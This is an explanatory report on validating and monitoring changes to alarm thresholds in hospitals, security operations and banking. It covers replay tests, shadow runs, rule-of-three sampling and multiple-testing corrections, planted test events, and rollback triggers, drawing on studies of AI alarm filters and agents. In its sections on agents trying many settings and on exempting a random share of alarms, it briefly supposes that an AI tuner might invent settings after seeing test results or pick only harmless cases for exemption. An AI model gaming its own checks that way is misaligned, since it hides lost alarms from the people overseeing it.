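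Newer systems also use language models to read a patient's notes. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues added a language model to an older model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, 2025). The older model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 1. Above 0.75, the alarm sounds whatever the language model finds. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model looks for symptoms of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and the alarm sounds only if sepsis remains a likely explanation.

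False alarms fell by about three-quarters, from 0.037 to 0.0087 per patient-hour, while sensitivity barely changed (72.9% to 72.1%). In live use in two emergency departments, sensitivity was 70.8% with or without the language model. Sensitivity may have held up partly because the older model alone raised alarms only at scores of 0.6 or higher, so the new system also checks patients who scored too low to trigger the old one. It still misses nearly three in ten cases of sepsis, but the filter seems to add very few misses. Restricting a filter to uncertain cases is probably the best idea in these studies.

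Kim and colleagues tested a more independent agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on their home readings. It looked up each patient's history, medication and notes, then sorted the reading into one of four levels, from a response within an hour to no action. It caught 92 of the 104 readings that needed a response within a day and raised 52 false alarms, while fixed limits caught 102 and raised 148 false alarms. The agent raised 96 fewer false alarms but missed ten more readings that needed a response, which is better only if missing a reading is less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

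That comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the agent also picked out 23 of the 24 emergencies, while the fixed limits put every alarm in one urgent queue. It found emergencies more reliably than individual clinicians did. But the 12 readings it missed went to a queue for review within 14 days or to nobody, so moving an alarm to a slower queue can amount to losing it. The reference standard was clinical opinion, not patient outcomes, and all three clinicians agreed on only 43% of readings. Kim and colleagues work for the company that developed the agent.

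The intensive care agent from Yang and colleagues anticipated 48 of 61 major treatments, such as starting a ventilator, with 271 alerts. The same language model without the agent's memory and special workflow anticipated 25, with 876 alerts. In seven of its 13 misses, the agent had noted the abnormality but judged that the patient didn't yet meet the criteria for treatment. Its rule against repeats caused one other miss. The researchers chose 100 stays with many events. Events would be less common on a typical ward, so there would probably be more false alarms for each true one.

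In *Veritas-RPM*, Misro, Sharma and Gowda (2026) tested a group of cooperating agents on 98 artificial cases, all false alarms. The system correctly suppressed 82, but because the cases included no real events, the test could not measure how often the system would miss one.

### Alarms that no automatic process should weaken

For some alarms, a single wrong adjustment could do more harm than years of false alarms. Four questions help to identify them:

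1. Would a missed event cause severe harm that nobody can undo?
2. Would people have too little time to notice the event in another way?
3. Is there no second detector? A second detector counts only if it has its own sensor and alerts someone who can act.
4. Are there too few past events to test a change?

If the answer to the first question and at least one of the others is yes, no rule, model or agent should weaken the alarm by itself, including by adding a delay or changing who receives it. One more yes is enough because a yes to each of the last three questions removes a different chance to catch a bad change. On the fourth question, a change that lost none of the 18 complications in the Amsterdam study could still lose about 15% of complications in the long run.

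| Alarm | Severe, irreversible harm? | What else matters | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped heart in intensive care | Yes | Staff have a few minutes at most | Yes |
| Aircraft too low near an airport | Yes | The crew has about a minute, and there are few past crashes | Yes |
| Pipeline rupture | Yes | There are few past ruptures on any one line | Yes |
| Newborn's oxygen slightly out of range | Rarely | A red alarm covers dangerous readings | No |
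| Logins from two distant cities | Rarely at this stage | There is time to ask the user, and there are many past examples | No |

A strict rule protecting the stopped-heart alarm could leave staff with all of its false alarms, and most of the stopped-heart alarms in Ramachandran's recordings were false. But the test only stops alarms from being weakened automatically. People can still fix the electrodes, install a better detector, or change the setting if they have strong evidence, as cardiologists did with defibrillators. They can also cut the less urgent alarms around a protected one, so that staff have more time and attention for it.

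## Testing a change before it takes effect

A change that looks harmless can still remove warnings that nobody expected to lose. A team can catch many of these losses beforehand, in five steps:

1. Write down the largest acceptable loss of true alarms.
2. Run the new settings on recorded data that contain known real events. This is a *replay test*.
3. Run the new settings on live data beside the old ones, without acting on them. This is a *shadow run*.
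4. Have people review the alarms that would disappear.
5. Accept or reject the change by a rule written before anyone saw the results.

The first and last steps take almost no effort, and they are probably the easiest to skip. Once a team sees that a change would remove 60% of its alarms, it will be tempted to explain away the one real event that the change would miss.

### How much loss to accept

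The acceptable loss of true alarms shouldn't automatically be zero. In the MADIT-RIT trial, the new defibrillator settings withheld treatment for many real arrhythmias, yet fewer patients died. A rule against losing any true alarm would have ruled out those settings. The limit should depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so it should be stricter for a stopped heart than for a brief dip in blood oxygen.

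Suppose the team with 10,000 events a day decides that it can lose at most one true alarm in 20. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 would lose 2.4 of its 9.3 true alarms a day, or about one in four, so the team should reject the change even though it would shorten the queue. In practice, the team wouldn't know these figures in advance, so the tests have to estimate them.

### Replaying recorded events

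A replay test should begin with the old settings. If the simulation can't reproduce the alarms that really sounded, there is little reason to trust its predictions for new settings. Van Rossum and colleagues checked this in a study of surgical patients in Amsterdam. Their simulation reproduced 96% of the 83 original alarms and added two that had never sounded. That is a good match, but some of the settings they compared differed by only two complications, so even a small error could matter.

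The researchers tried six kinds of change one at a time. Only lowering the minimum breathing rate and heart rate at night cut alarms without catching fewer complications. This change was unlikely to miss complications because every true alarm in the recordings came from a reading that was too high. The researchers also tried three versions of each change and then many combinations, all on the same 18 complications. With that many attempts, the best result will usually look better than it is.

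A replay shows little about safety unless somebody has marked the real events in the recordings. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, replayed 44,900 hours of blood-oxygen readings from 962 patient records, using 44 combinations of alarm limit and delay. Moving from a limit of 90% with a 15-second delay to 88% with 25 seconds removed 62% of the alarms. But they did not count patients in trouble, so the result doesn't show how many real events the new settings would miss.

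They did find that the share of alarms for dips that ended within a minute fell from 71% to 27%, and they suggest that the remaining alarms are more likely to matter. They may be right, but a longer delay always removes alarms for the shortest dips first, whether or not those dips were dangerous.

The old alarms also affected what happened next in the recordings. If an alarm brought a nurse who turned up the oxygen, the recording may show a dip that ended after 20 seconds. In a replay, a 25-second delay would seem to remove an unnecessary alarm, even though the dip was short because of that alarm. Reviewers need the nursing notes as well, because the oxygen readings alone don't show that a nurse stepped in.

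### Running both settings on live data

A shadow run tests the new settings on current patients or network traffic, including the missing data and faulty equipment that cleaned-up recordings often leave out. The old settings keep raising alarms, so nobody loses protection. If the tuner learns from alarms that people have handled, the shadow run is also the last chance to collect their judgments on the alarms it is about to remove, because people are still responding to them.

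*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a shadow run in British hospitals, in which an AI system read chest X-rays but radiologists and other clinicians couldn't see its output. The team reviewed the output afterwards and used it to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

Many shadow runs omit the most useful check, which is whether the system's output matches what was actually true. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 papers describing silent trials, as shadow runs are called in medicine. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the AI's output against the patients' actual clinical condition. There are no formal guidelines for these trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in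 medicine* (2026) calls this "concerning".

How long a shadow run should last depends on how often real events occur. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lost true alarm, the team must run it long enough to expect three lost alarms. In the 10,000-event example, that takes little more than a day. If a security team gets one true alarm a month and the new settings would lose a quarter of them, the run takes a year.

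Even a long shadow run won't show events that both settings miss. It also can't show whether staff would respond faster to a shorter list of alarms, because they still receive the long one.

### How many clean cases are enough?

The replay and the shadow run both produce a list of alarms that the new settings would remove. Reviewers should judge a random sample of these, mixed with some alarms that would stay, so that they don't assume every alarm they see is false.

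Suppose they check n removed alarms, sampled independently, and none is true. If the real share of true alarms among those removed is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed zero deaths from new keyhole operations after treating a limited number of patients.

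| Upper bound on the true share | Alarms to review if none is true | Alarms to review if one is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

*When ICDs Do Not Deliver* found no undetected arrhythmia among 849 patients. By the same rule, that result was compatible with a rate of one in 283, or about 14 patients in a clinic of 4,000.

All of this assumes that reviewers recognise true alarms. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. If reviewers miss three in ten true alarms, establishing the 5% bound takes 85 clean cases instead of 59.

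The rule also applies to subgroups, as the drug-safety guide *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only five of the 59 clean cases were stopped-heart alarms, the upper bound for that type would be 45%.

### A test on 5,037 heart alarms

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) describes such a test for a model that filters alarms. The test used a public collection of 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia (VT), a dangerously fast heart rhythm, from intensive care units in three American hospitals. At least two experts had labelled each alarm, and 1,441 were true.

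The model uses the heart and pulse signals from just before the alarm to estimate the probability that the alarm is true. The system *suppresses* the alarm if the probability is low, *retains* it if the probability is high, and otherwise *defers* it to a person. Deferring avoids a forced choice when the evidence is poor. But in this study, deferring only marks an alarm as needing review, so a hospital would still have to decide whether a deferred alarm makes a sound.

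Syed and Yasaei wanted 95% confidence that no more than 5% of suppressed alarms were true. For each setting, they counted the suppressed alarms (n) in a labelled sample and the true alarms among them (k). They then calculated the exact binomial upper bound, the share of true alarms at which the chance of finding k or fewer among n falls to a fixed level. If k is zero and the level is 5%, this is the calculation behind the rule of three. A setting passes if its upper bound is no higher than 5%.

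### Correcting for many attempts

A 5% level is suitable for testing one setting, but Syed and Yasaei tested 885. They combined 59 cut-offs for the model's probability with 15 cut-offs for a second score, which measured how complete and clean the signals were. If each unsafe setting has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, someone who tries hundreds will probably find one that does.

Their solution follows *Learn then Test* (2021), a general method for choosing a model's settings. It treats every setting as too risky until the data provide enough evidence against that assumption, and it demands stronger evidence when there are more settings to test. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of settings. With 885 settings, the number of clean cases needed for a 5% bound is

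n = ln(0.05 ÷ 885) ÷ ln(0.95) = 190.7

So each setting needs 191 clean cases instead of 59. With only the 59 probability cut-offs, it needs 138.

The requirement grows slowly with the number of settings, so even a million settings would need only 328 clean cases each. This matters for AI agents, which can try a huge number of settings in an afternoon. But the correction works only if the agent lists all the settings in advance. If it invents new settings after looking at the test results, nobody knows how many to correct for. It would be safer to let the agent experiment on one set of recordings and then test its single final choice on another set it has never seen.

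To find out whether the correction was worth the trouble, Syed and Yasaei compared four ways of choosing among the 59 cut-offs. They did this 15 times, using five divisions of the data and training the model three times on each. They then checked the chosen setting on alarms they had kept aside. Three of the four ways limit the share of suppressed alarms that are true:

| Rule for choosing a setting | Runs that chose one | Runs that then exceeded the 5% limit | False alarms suppressed |
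|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share of true alarms is within 5% | 15 | 10 | 83% |
| Exact upper bound is within 5%, no correction | 14 | 3 | 72% |
| Exact upper bound is within 5%, with correction | 14 | 0 | 57% |

Most people would use the first rule without thinking about it, and it exceeded its limit two times out of three. The corrected rule never exceeded the limit, but it left staff with 43% of the false alarms instead of 17%. A hospital that could tolerate a slightly larger loss would do better to write down a higher limit than to skip the correction.

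The fourth way, split conformal prediction, instead limits the share of all true alarms that the system suppresses. It never exceeded its 5% limit and suppressed 68% of false alarms, but it does not guarantee a limit on the share of suppressed alarms that are true.

### What the model achieved

The main results come from the collection's official test set of 482 alarms, of which 137 were true. With the 59 cut-offs, the system silenced an average of 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of true ones over three trainings of the model. The numbers of true alarms silenced in the three trainings were two, three and one.

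These figures are very good, but the test was small. Losing three of 137 is compatible with losing up to about 5.5% in the long run. The collection also leaves out alarms that the experts couldn't label with confidence, which would presumably be harder for the model too. Syed and Yasaei say that nothing in the study is validated for bedside use.

The full set of 885 settings did slightly worse, suppressing 70.4% of false alarms. The signal-quality score didn't improve the choice of alarms to suppress, so the extra settings only made the correction stricter.

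For these results, Syed and Yasaei chose the setting and checked its limit on the same labelled alarms, which the correction permits. They also tried a stricter, *held-out* version, in which they chose a setting on one part of the data and checked it on another. On the official split, two of the three trainings passed, with either 59 or 885 settings. The 15 runs on the other divisions of the data did much worse:

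| Settings tried | Runs that passed | False alarms suppressed, averaged over all 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4.9% |
| 30 | 7 | 21.4% |
| 59 | 6 | 19.9% |
| 885 | 1 | 3.9% |
| Number chosen from the first part of the data | 8 | 28.7% |

A set of three settings may not include a good one, but testing 885 requires a correction so strict that hardly any setting can pass. The approach in the last row looks best, but Syed and Yasaei thought of it after seeing how badly the 885 settings had done, so somebody should try it on new data before relying on it.

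When a run fails, the system suppresses no alarms. The cause is usually that there were too few labelled alarms to show that the model is safe, so a failure doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Syed and Yasaei had 1,555 alarms for choosing and checking settings in these runs. They estimate that every run would pass the 5% limit with about 2,000 alarms when there are 59 settings to choose from, or 4,000 when there are 885. A 2% limit would take more than 8,000. Few hospitals have close to that many expert-labelled alarms of one type.

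### Two ways to measure the loss

Syed and Yasaei limit the share of suppressed alarms that were true. A patient would be more interested in the share of true alarms that the system suppressed. Both start from the same number of lost alarms but divide it by different totals:

share of suppressed alarms that were true = true alarms suppressed ÷ all alarms suppressed

share of true alarms suppressed = true alarms suppressed ÷ all true alarms

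The 15 runs tested every alarm three times, so they included 4,323 chances to silence a true alarm. With a 5% limit and 885 settings, the system silenced 105 of them, or 2.4%. With a 10% limit, it silenced 690, or 16%. That was still within the limit, which applied to the share of suppressed alarms that were true, and the 690 made up only 6.8% of the 10,138 alarms suppressed.

Doubling the limit therefore multiplied the number of lost alarms by more than six. The looser setting suppressed many more alarms, and a larger share of them were true. The figure of 105 also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because four of the 15 runs found no acceptable setting under the 5% limit and silenced nothing. Syed and Yasaei note the difference between the two limits and recommend judging their method by the 5% results.

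The two measures can differ much more when real events are rare. In the 10,000-event example, the change that loses a quarter of all true alarms removes about 607 alarms a day, of which only 0.4% are true, well below a 5% limit. A reviewer who checked 59 of the removed alarms would have a 79% chance of finding no true ones.

Reviewers would need to check about 3,900 removed alarms, and find that all were false, to show that this team would lose at most one true alarm in 20. A replay test could show the same thing with 59 recorded real events, if the old settings had caught them all and the new ones did too. Recordings of real events are therefore worth collecting and keeping, even if it takes years to get 59.

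### When a clean result can't be trusted

The formulas assume that each case is an independent draw from the same mix of events that the new settings will handle, which is rarely quite true.

Alarms from one patient tend to resemble each other. The 5,037 heart alarms came from only 2,260 recordings, and in the blood-oxygen study by Lansdowne and colleagues, a tenth of the patient records accounted for 57% of the alarms. If 59 clean alarms all come from one restless patient, they are closer to one case than to 59. Syed and Yasaei repeated their analysis by resampling whole recordings instead of single alarms, and none of their decisions changed. But they call this check approximate, and the data don't show which recordings belong to the same patient. As a simple precaution, other teams can sample one alarm per patient, or one per computer or pipeline.

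A limit that holds on average can also fail for one group of alarms. About 6% of the alarms in the 15 runs had no usable pulse signal. Among the suppressed alarms in this group, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were true, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) when all the signals were present. A hospital could choose not to suppress any alarm that lacks a usable pulse signal, which would let few extra false alarms through because the group is so small.

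Conditions can also change after the test. *REFINE*, the system that updates itself from security analysts' decisions, has an AI agent that follows written instructions for closing alerts. The system accepts new instructions only if the agent catches every threat in a replay test of 100 past alerts. If no version passes, people keep handling the alerts, which is a sensible rule to set in advance.

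The researchers tried this on four kinds of alert at a large company, and REFINE found instructions that passed for each. They then tested the agent on 150 later alerts of each kind. It still caught every threat in three of the kinds, although one of those had only five. In the fourth, it caught 81%, missing about 12 of 60 threats.

For that fourth kind, the agent had caught all 40 threats in the replay. If those had been a fresh random sample, the share of missed threats would have been below 7.5% by the rule of three. But REFINE had repeatedly rewritten the instructions using the same 100 alerts, so the perfect score came partly from fitting the instructions to those alerts. The later threats may also have been different. The rival methods did worse on these alerts, catching 49% and 58%, so the gate was probably still useful.

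Attackers are a harder problem because they can choose what the detector sees. Suppose a filter wrongly closes alerts for one kind of attack. If that kind made up 1% of past attacks, a replay would show only a small loss, but an attacker who discovers the weakness can use that method every time. Security teams can add staged attacks to the replay, but these cover only the methods their staff think of.

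For rare disasters, there may be almost no past events to replay. If a pipeline operator has one rupture on record and the new settings detect it, the operator can be 95% confident only that the settings would miss no more than 95% of ruptures. Simulated events can at least expose a gross mistake. On Guam, simulating one aircraft descending too low towards the airport would have shown the FAA that its change had silenced the warning. A subtler change, such as a slightly lower altitude limit, could pass that test and still leave a real crew too little time to climb.

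## Watching what is suppressed after the change

A change can pass every test and still start to lose true alarms months later, because attackers switch methods, a hospital buys new equipment, or somebody edits a related setting. There are four useful ways to look for such losses, and none is enough alone:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| People review a random sample of suppressed alarms | Roughly how many true alarms the settings are hiding | Events that never raised an alarm in the first place |
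| A random share of events is exempt from suppression | The same, while there is still time to respond | The same |
| Somebody plants test events | Whether the system catches events of a known kind | Failures on kinds that nobody thought to plant |
| A regular test signal travels the whole alarm path | Whether an alarm can still get from the sensor to a person | Whether the detector would catch a weak or unusual event |

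### Reviewing 3,000 alarms out of a million

Suppose a system suppresses 1,000,000 alarms in a month, and reviewers check a random 3,000 of them and find no true ones. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of true alarms is 0.1%, so the system could still be suppressing about 1,000 true alarms a month. Even this weak guarantee takes 100 hours of review at two minutes per alarm, and lowering the bound to 100 true alarms would take 1,000 hours.

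Reviewers can often do better by concentrating on alarms that scored just below the threshold, where true ones are most likely. Suppose the million suppressed alarms include 500 true ones, and 400 of those are among the 50,000 with the highest scores. A plain random sample of 3,000 would contain 1.5 true alarms on average, and 22% of the time it would contain none. If the reviewers instead take 2,000 of their 3,000 from just below the threshold, they should find about 16:

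| Score | Suppressed | Reviewed | Each reviewed alarm stands for | True alarms found | Estimated true alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 2,000 | 25 | 16 | 400 |
| Further below | 200,000 | 500 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Far below | 750,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate for each group is its size divided by the number reviewed, multiplied by the number of true alarms found. Without weighting, 16 true alarms in 3,000 reviewed would give an estimate of about 5,300 suppressed true alarms, more than ten times the real number. The weighted estimate for the top group is 400, with a 95% range of roughly 230 to 650.

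The drawback is that reviewers now know less about the other groups. After 500 clean reviews, the lowest group could still contain 4,500 true alarms, compared with 1,000 if they had sampled evenly. Heavy sampling near the threshold is therefore a good way to find an expected kind of loss, but it does little to rule out an unexpected one. If even one true alarm turns up far below the threshold, someone should find out why it scored so low, although one alarm is too few for a good estimate.

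### U.S. Bank measured its losses, then stopped

American banks have to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the government. U.S. Bank's software checked transactions against 22 rules. From at least 2009 until 2014, the bank capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that enforces these reporting requirements. The caps let the bank manage with few investigators. In 2012 it had about 30, for more than $340 billion in assets.

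Between 2007 and 2012, the bank also tested the effect of its caps by having investigators review a sample of alerts from just below the limits as if they had been above. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, puts the share at "more than 25 percent, and as much as 80 percent". These figures are compatible, since the averages for the four tested rules ranged from 30% to 80%. A report doesn't prove a crime, only records a suspicion, but by the bank's own standards about half of the activity just below the limits deserved one.

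Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. The bank ended the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped testing because the tests kept showing a problem it wasn't fixing. The head of the anti-money-laundering programme had warned as early as 2009 that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the results meant more reviews were needed.

The bank also blocked any new alert on an account that had triggered one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review in 2013 estimated that this had suppressed about 6,888 useful alerts from just three of the 22 rules.

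During the investigation, the bank reviewed six months of past transactions. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, this produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. That is far below the 50% in the earlier tests. The comparison is rough because the later review also covered other failures, but a lower rate is expected further from the threshold. Applying the 50% figure to all the missed alerts would probably have greatly overestimated the number of missed reports.

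In February 2018, the bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million to settle criminal charges, of which $75 million went to the bank's main regulator. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million but counted most of it as already covered, leaving $70 million to pay. The law firm Paul, Weiss puts the total at $613 million, including a penalty from the Federal Reserve (*U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions*, 2018). The settlements also covered other failings, such as not reporting a customer who laundered money from an illegal lending business, so it's impossible to say what the caps alone cost the bank.

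The sampling was cheap and found the loss, and the staff who ran it understood what it meant. But the bank had not set a rule in advance requiring someone to lower the threshold when the share of reports got too high.

### Exempting a random share

A review of suppressed alarms may come too late to help the patient or company affected. An alternative is to let through a small random share of the alarms that would otherwise be suppressed, sending them to the usual people at the usual time with nothing to distinguish them from other alarms.

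In the earlier example of 10,000 events a day, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 removes about 607 alarms a day, of which 2.4 are true. If the system exempts 5% of the removed alarms, the team gets 30 alarms a day on top of its 69, and these include about one true alarm every eight days. Multiplying the number of true exempt alarms by 20 gives an estimate of the total loss. The chance of seeing none in a month is only 3%, so a month is long enough to discover that this change is losing real events.

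Verdicts on the exempt alarms also help correct a tuner's one-sided feedback. The tuner has to count each verdict 20 times, because it represents 20 alarms.

The system can exempt a random 5% of individual alarms from suppression, or a random 5% of whole computers. If it exempts alarms, an intrusion that sets off ten of them has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. If it exempts computers, an intrusion on one computer has only a 5% chance of being visible, but the analysts then see all of its alarms together. Exempting whole computers or patients also lets analysts compare outcomes under the old and new settings, as in the MADIT-RIT defibrillator trial. In security, the list of exempt computers should be secret and change often, or an intruder can avoid them. The tuner shouldn't choose the exempt cases itself, since it could pick only obviously harmless ones.

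### Reminders that stopped at a Boston hospital

Sampling and exemption both start from an alarm that the detector raised, so they miss faults that keep it from raising one. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes two automatic reminders at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that failed for years, leaving no alarms to sample.

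One reminder concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. It prompted doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and hadn't had a test in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code in the records system changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, so it kept searching for 40.

The failure was hard to see. Patients who were taking amiodarone before the change kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients weren't due a reminder for a year, so at first nothing changed. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as old patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started. One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear for some test patients during a demonstration. By then the system had missed an estimated 9,774 reminders,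 or 29% of the expected number.

The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active reminders and looked for odd patterns. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days, while the reminders for children aged one, three and four continued. Somebody had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident, without specifying which answers should match, so no child could meet them. The hospital's change log had no record of the edit and the automatic audit log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

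An estimated 176,708 lead reminders never appeared. The number of children affected is much smaller, because the same reminder can appear many times for one child. The study didn't measure whether any of them were harmed.

Faults that caused too many reminders were found much faster. After one software upgrade, the system recommended a mammogram and a cholesterol test for a healthy two-month-old boy, and many users complained immediately. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital computer systems. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only nine had found any through regular testing. The sample was small and not representative, but relying on users is risky when the fault is a missing alarm. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes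 nine more cases from various healthcare organisations, including alerts that failed to appear.

### Planting test events

Test events have to enter the system the same way as new real events. A made-up patient in the records system would have exposed the amiodarone fault as soon as a reminder was due, but only if somebody had entered the prescription after the code changed. With a test patient from 2008, the prescription would have kept the old code and the test would have passed every day.

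Planting artificial signals among real ones is an old idea. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes a 1964 text in which Broadbent notes that people had "often" suggested it for radar monitors and factory inspectors. Airports now do this on a huge scale with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. The security officer, or screener, presses a button when something looks suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether it was a planted image.

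In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The scores on planted images predicted the covert test results. Earlier evidence was mixed, and one study found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.

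A reasonably reliable score for one screener required about 100 planted images, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten. At this airport, 2.9% of bags got a planted image, so a screener would have to check about 3,400 bags to see 100 of them. The resulting score is good enough only for a first indication, and Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard when the result has consequences for the screener.

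Planted images can also look fake. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to look for the flaws, their scores will overstate how well they find real weapons. The study also used weighting. Screeners had missed only about a tenth of all planted images, but the researchers drew a quarter of their sample from these misses and then weighted the results to correct for this.

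Testing programmes can also decay. GAO's *Aviation Security*, an audit for the US Congress, found that American airports' data on planted images were incomplete for every year from 2009 to 2014, and that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had not analysed them nationally. Grover (2016), in *Aviation Security*, told the Senate that an independent contractor's tests indicated that the TSA's own covert tests probably made screeners look better than they were, so it is worth having outsiders run some of the tests.

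Airports also hope that planted images will keep screeners alert, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite laboratory studies in which making targets rare raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. The evidence that planting targets helps is weaker. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven fixes that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, and these bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. So planted events seem more useful for measuring a loss in detection than for preventing it.

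Threat image projection tests only the screener, because the software inserts the weapon into the X-ray image. A covert test with a real weapon also tests the X-ray machine. Similarly, a fake security alert placed in the queue shows whether analysts respond. Running a harmless imitation of an attack on a real computer also shows whether the detector picks it up and whether a filter removes the alert before analysts see it. The imitation attack is the better test after retuning, because retuning changed the filters.

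If analysts close a staged attack as a false positive because it was "only a test", a tuner that learns from their verdicts will learn to ignore real attacks of the same kind. Analysts should label the alarm as true and mark it as planted, so that nobody counts it when estimating how common attacks are.

### Proving that the path still works

Many systems send a regular "still running" message, but that message shows only that the software is on. The altitude warning system on Guam was running normally while its settings blocked nearly every warning. A useful test signal starts at or near the sensor, passes through the same filters as a real alarm, and arrives where a person would see it.

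A separate system should check for the signal at fixed times and raise an alarm if it doesn't arrive, since a broken alarm path can't be relied on to report its own failure. With a weekly signal, the path could be broken for almost seven days before anyone knew. Hourly signals would be a nuisance if a nurse had to acknowledge each one, so software can confirm most of them. A person still needs to confirm a few, because software can't show that somebody is carrying the pager.

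The test signal is usually strong, so it will get through even if a new threshold blocks weaker real events. It can therefore reveal broken connections and missing recipients, but it is a poor measure of sensitivity.

### Signs that a change has gone wrong

Reviewers can check for lost warnings by taking every incident that came to light, by any route, and counting how many had raised an alarm first. This is more informative than the total number of alarms. If alarms fall by 90% after a change but a hospital has as many emergencies as before, or a company has to clean as many infected computers, most of the missing alarms may still have been false. In the 10,000-event example, the share of incidents that had raised an alarm would fall from 93% to 69%. If 20 incidents a month come to light, about 14 would have had an alarm instead of 19, which should be noticeable within a few months. Incidents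 that nobody discovers aren't counted, so the real share is probably lower.

Another bad sign is that outsiders find events first. The Department of Justice told Target about its data breach, and a gas company employee told Enbridge about the oil in the creek. In both cases alarms had sounded and staff hadn't acted on them, so discovery by outsiders shows that warnings are being lost, but not whether retuning is the cause.

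One type of alarm may also go silent while others continue, as the lead reminder did. If alarms of one type occur independently and λ of them were expected by now, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). With three expected alarms, this is 5%. That threshold would be too loose for a hospital watching 201 reminders, since about ten would look suspicious by chance. With ten expected alarms, the chance is about one in 22,000. The lead reminder normally appeared about 200 times a day, so a check like this would have caught the failure on its first day of silence. For an alarm that sounds once a month, the same check would take ten months, so planting events is the only practical option.

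Complete silence is also easier to detect than a partial loss of alerts. This check would have missed the problem with the amiodarone reminder, which never stopped completely. Comparing the number of reminders with the number of patients taking the drug would have had a much better chance of catching it.

### When to restore the old settings automatically

Restoring the settings from before a change is called a *rollback*. It should be automatic where the evidence is clear, because people who made a change tend to find reasons to wait, as U.S. Bank did. The team has to save the old settings, practise restoring them, and write down the triggers before the change goes live:

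| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| The end-to-end signal fails after a change | Undo the change and call the engineer on duty |
| A planted event fails to set off a protected alarm, such as one for a stopped heart | Restore that alarm's old settings |
| The system misses four or more of 20 other planted events | Restore the settings for that kind of event |
| The weighted estimate of lost true alarms exceeds the agreed limit | Restore the settings for the groups where the losses are |
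| One kind of alarm is silent when ten should have sounded | Restore its settings and have someone investigate |

The third trigger is looser because some misses are normal. Suppose the system is meant to catch 95% of one kind of event, and the team plants 20 a week. Even if nothing is wrong, the system will miss at least one event in 64% of weeks, so a rollback after every miss would make the new settings unusable. It will miss four or more in only 1.6% of weeks. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the chance of four or more misses is 89%, so the team would probably find out in the first week.

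A rollback brings the false alarms back. A team used to 69 alarms a day may suddenly face 677, so it is better to restore only the affected part and warn the staff. Rolling back a device that acts by itself can also be dangerous. If a clinic had restored the old defibrillator settings after one untreated arrhythmia, it would have exposed all its other patients to settings that the MADIT-RIT trial linked to more deaths. In such cases, a trigger should alert an expert without changing the settings.

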